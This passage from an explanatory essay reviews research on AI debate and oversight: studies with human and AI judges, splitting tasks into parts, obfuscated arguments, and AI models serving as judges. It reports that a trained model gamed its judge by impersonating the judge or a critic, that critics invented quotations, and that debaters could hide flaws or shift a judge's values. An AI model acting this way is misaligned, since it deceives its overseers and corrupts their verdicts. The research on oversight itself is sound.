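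The two studies from 2024 disagreed about how far debate helps. In one, the debaters could read a text that the non-expert judges could not see. Debates between stronger models helped these judges, and making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate. In the other, judges who had the same information as the debaters did not consistently do better with debate than when answering alone. Some of debate's early success therefore came from showing judges passages they could not otherwise read, which does not necessarily help a teacher who can see the work but can't understand it.

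Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on 507 people without hiding a text from them. The questions covered ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft. Each participant chose between two statements, read an exchange and chose again. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued over three turns of up to 100 words each.

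| What people read | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| A debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| A debate, with a different question on the same topic afterwards | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| A conversation with a single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| A debate, with groups voting and confident votes counting more | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Only the first and last changes were statistically significant. The people in the first row also started below 50%, so some of their improvement could have come from guessing again. Even after a debate, they were wrong 42% of the time. Discussing the debate in small groups did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%. People were more accurate when they were confident. After a debate, judgements made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but these were only 28% of the total.

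A judge needs to follow both arguments in a debate and recognise a successful refutation, but doesn't need to know the answer beforehand. If most people find the same false argument more convincing than the true one, adding more judges won't help.

### Splitting a task into parts

A large question can sometimes turn on a small one that the teacher can answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give an example in which an AI system writes a complicated change to a program:

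1. A second system claims that one function in the new code returns the wrong value for a certain input.
2. The first system goes through the function step by step to show that the value is right.
3. The second system disputes one step, which relies on code from a standard library.
4. The first system cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the documentation describes a different version from the one in use.

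The teacher now only has to check which version is in use, but must still be able to do this correctly without help and see that the answer settles the original dispute.

Beth Barnes described a version without debaters on the podcast AXRP (2021). Developers train a model to imitate a person doing small tasks. The person then works on a larger problem by handing parts of it to this model, and the developers train a second model to imitate the person and the first model working as a team. Repeating the process should produce a model that does the work of a very large team, if people can divide the problem sensibly at each stage.

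Splitting also lets people check a sample instead of everything. In an example from Li and colleagues, an AI system defends a statistical assumption by claiming that most published papers in the field support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and the system claims that 66 support the assumption. If there is no majority, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of the 66 claims are false. A critic that picks one of the 66 at random has about a one in four chance of finding a false claim. With ten picks, the chance of finding at least one is about 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or 94%.

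If the system says that only 50 of the 99 papers support its conclusion, a false claim about one of them could overturn the majority, so the critic would have to check all 50. Under the rules Li and colleagues propose, the critic can object that the argument is too fragile, and the system then loses.

The same method works when each paper's support depends on further claims. If the chance is one in four at each of three levels, one debate in 64 ends at a false statement, so about 190 debates give a 95% chance of finding one. Checking everything would mean judging almost a million statements (99³). Li and colleagues prove that no method that relies only on people's verdicts can do substantially better. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) also concludes that a judge may need to inspect very little of a debate.

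### Arguments that hide their weak step

These savings depend on the critic being able to find errors. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported on tests of debate with human debaters and judges. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. This became known as the obfuscated arguments problem.

For example, suppose a dishonest debater defends a wrong answer with 100 plausible steps, one of which is false. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong but not which step to attack, and a random guess has a 1% chance of being right. The judge can't side with the critic by default, because a sound argument with 100 difficult steps would look the same.

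Writing out every step of an argument in a form that people can check would leave no place for a flaw to be hidden. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this version can be far too long to produce, even when the version that an AI system can check is short.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues changed the rules instead. One debater splits the claim into parts, and the other only estimates how likely each part is to be true. The first debater must then pick an estimate and argue that it is too high or too low. If the argument contains an error that neither debater can locate, the second can give many parts a low probability. The flawed argument then loses because the first debater can't show that any particular estimate is wrong.

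The drawback is that some true arguments also lose. A proof can fail because of one wrong step, and an argument that depends on many uncertain steps all being right is fragile in the same way. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because people's judgements are imprecise, so an argument that fails after one small misjudgement deserves suspicion. Their guarantee is useful only for questions where at least one argument for the right answer can withstand such misjudgements.

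### Parts on which experts disagree

Bowkis and colleagues, of the UK's AI Security Institute, doubt that splitting will be enough for some of the most important questions. Their example is a plan in which AI agents do the research to make the next generation of AI systems safe. The final product is an estimate of the probability that the next system is not secretly pursuing a goal of its own. They argue that this estimate could be badly wrong even if the agents are not trying to deceive anyone.

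One reason is that some of the parts still require judgement. A reviewer might have to decide how far the results of an experiment on a small, deliberately flawed model apply to a much larger one. Experts disagree on such questions, but the usual theory of debate assumes that one person can answer each part correctly. Splitting still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but Bowkis and colleagues consider it an open question how often this is true.

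The other reason is that the reviewer has to combine the parts into a conclusion. Suppose ten studies each suggest that a system is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, and there is a 5% chance that the theory is wrong in a way that invalidates them all, the chance is at least one in 20. A reviewer could judge every study accurately and still be far too confident in the conclusion by treating the errors as independent.

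AI agents could make related errors more common, because copies of one model share the same training. Human reviewers also share biases, and training an AI on their approval leaves behind the errors they are least likely to notice. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that existing methods, including debate, lack a good way to combine uncertain findings whose errors are related.

### Letting an AI system judge

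Human judges are slow and expensive, so developers often use AI systems instead. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2025) ranked 15 language models by how well they wrote answers and by how well they judged other models' answers, using GPT-4o as the standard for both. The two rankings correlated at 0.97 on a set of mostly technical tasks and at 0.84 on a more open-ended set.

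The researchers had left out more than half of the comparisons, because GPT-4o changed its verdict when they swapped the order of the answers. With those comparisons included, the correlations fell to 0.79 and 0.74. A model that shared GPT-4o's preferences would tend to rank well on both measures, even if those preferences were poor.

If models that write better answers are generally better judges, developers can find good judges by looking for good writers. But this pattern is less encouraging for using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, since the weaker model would tend to be a worse judge. A judge of equal ability may miss the same errors as the model it judges. When GPT-4o set the standard, an earlier version of GPT-4o ranked second as a judge, and when a Claude model set it, another Claude model ranked first. The correlation is also across models, so it doesn't show whether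 any one model can reliably judge its own answers.

A critic can make up for some of a judge's weakness. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems. Adding a critic clearly improved the judge's verdicts in three pairs, mainly by helping it reject wrong answers, and made no difference in the other two. A single critique gave almost all the benefit, and further rounds of argument had no measurable effect.

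The successful pairs differed from the others in that the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims. In a sample of correct verdicts after full debates, the judges that benefited did their own checking at least 91% of the time. The other two did so 31% and 53% of the time, down from 82% and 67% without a critic. Human teachers might also stop checking once a critic seems to be doing it for them, although this experiment didn't test that.

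Judging is harder during training, because the model is rewarded for whatever convinces the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained comments impersonating the judge or a critic. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell.

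The model reached 74.7% accuracy when a critic trained alongside it, compared with a peak of 72.6% without one, and it stayed accurate for much longer. A model trained on the true answers reached 77.3%. But in early trials the critic won almost every debate with long critiques that swayed the judge, so the researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words. When they weakened the judge, the critic often invented quotations. Kenton and colleagues think training by debate will probably teach systems to exploit the judge unless developers restrict what the systems can do.

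Using several AI judges doesn't solve the problem if they are too similar. Carro and colleagues formed panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and instructed some of them to hold a false belief about the topic. When the judges discussed a debate, those in a correct minority gave up the right answer 17% of the time, while those in a mistaken minority adopted it 9% of the time. In panels of different models, judges in a correct minority gave up the right answer 11% of the time, and those in a mistaken minority adopted it 28% of the time. With single AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72% to 48%.

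### When the teacher is unsure what to value

The experiments on debate and AI critics mostly used questions with known answers, such as whether a program works or whether a statement about aircraft is true. The newcomer to a job who can't decide whether to file papers by project or by date has a different problem. A critic could point out that filing by date would scatter the receipts from one trip across five folders. Two debaters could argue about which papers people in this job usually need in a hurry. This information is useful, and it might settle the matter if the newcomer was unsure about the facts.

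They might also leave a question about what the newcomer cares about, such as how much a calm-looking desk matters compared with finding papers quickly. Splitting the task eventually leads to this question too, and nobody else can check the newcomer's answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that formal theories of debate treat people's judgements as defining what is correct. If the newcomer gives one answer this week and another next month, the same debate can have different winners without either side making a mistake.

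Kenton and colleagues warn that when there is no objective truth to appeal to, a judge may find it much harder to tell a sound argument from a flattering or merely plausible one. Debaters can also influence a judge without lying. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) show that rules that guarantee a correct verdict can still leave debaters free to choose which true points to raise and how to frame them. In their mathematical model, a debater can use these small choices to convey information unrelated to the question, in amounts that can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

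Holland and colleagues did not study changes in what people value, but a debater rewarded for winning has a reason to try to cause them. It could keep mentioning the misery of searching for a lost receipt until the newcomer cared more about speed than calm. The other debater could expose a false claim about receipts, but it can't refute a true one that changes what the newcomer cares about. It can only respond by describing the pleasure of a clear desk, which may not have a stronger effect.
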